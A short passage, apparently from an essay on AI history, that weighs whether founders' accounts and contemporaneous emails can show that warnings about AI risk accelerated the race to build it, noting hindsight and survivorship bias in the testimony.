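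The founders' own accounts cannot settle whether the promise of rescue sped up the race. They can establish that Legg heard a talk or that Yudkowsky made an introduction, but founders who remember being inspired do not know what they would have done otherwise. Emails from the time are better evidence than later recollections, because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. But Altman was writing to interest Musk, who already distrusted Google, and may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

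The testimony is also one-sided because it comes mostly from people who heard the warnings and became famous by founding AI companies. Interviewers ask them about their motives, but nobody knows how many people heard the same warnings and decided to stay out of AI, or how much they would have added to the race.
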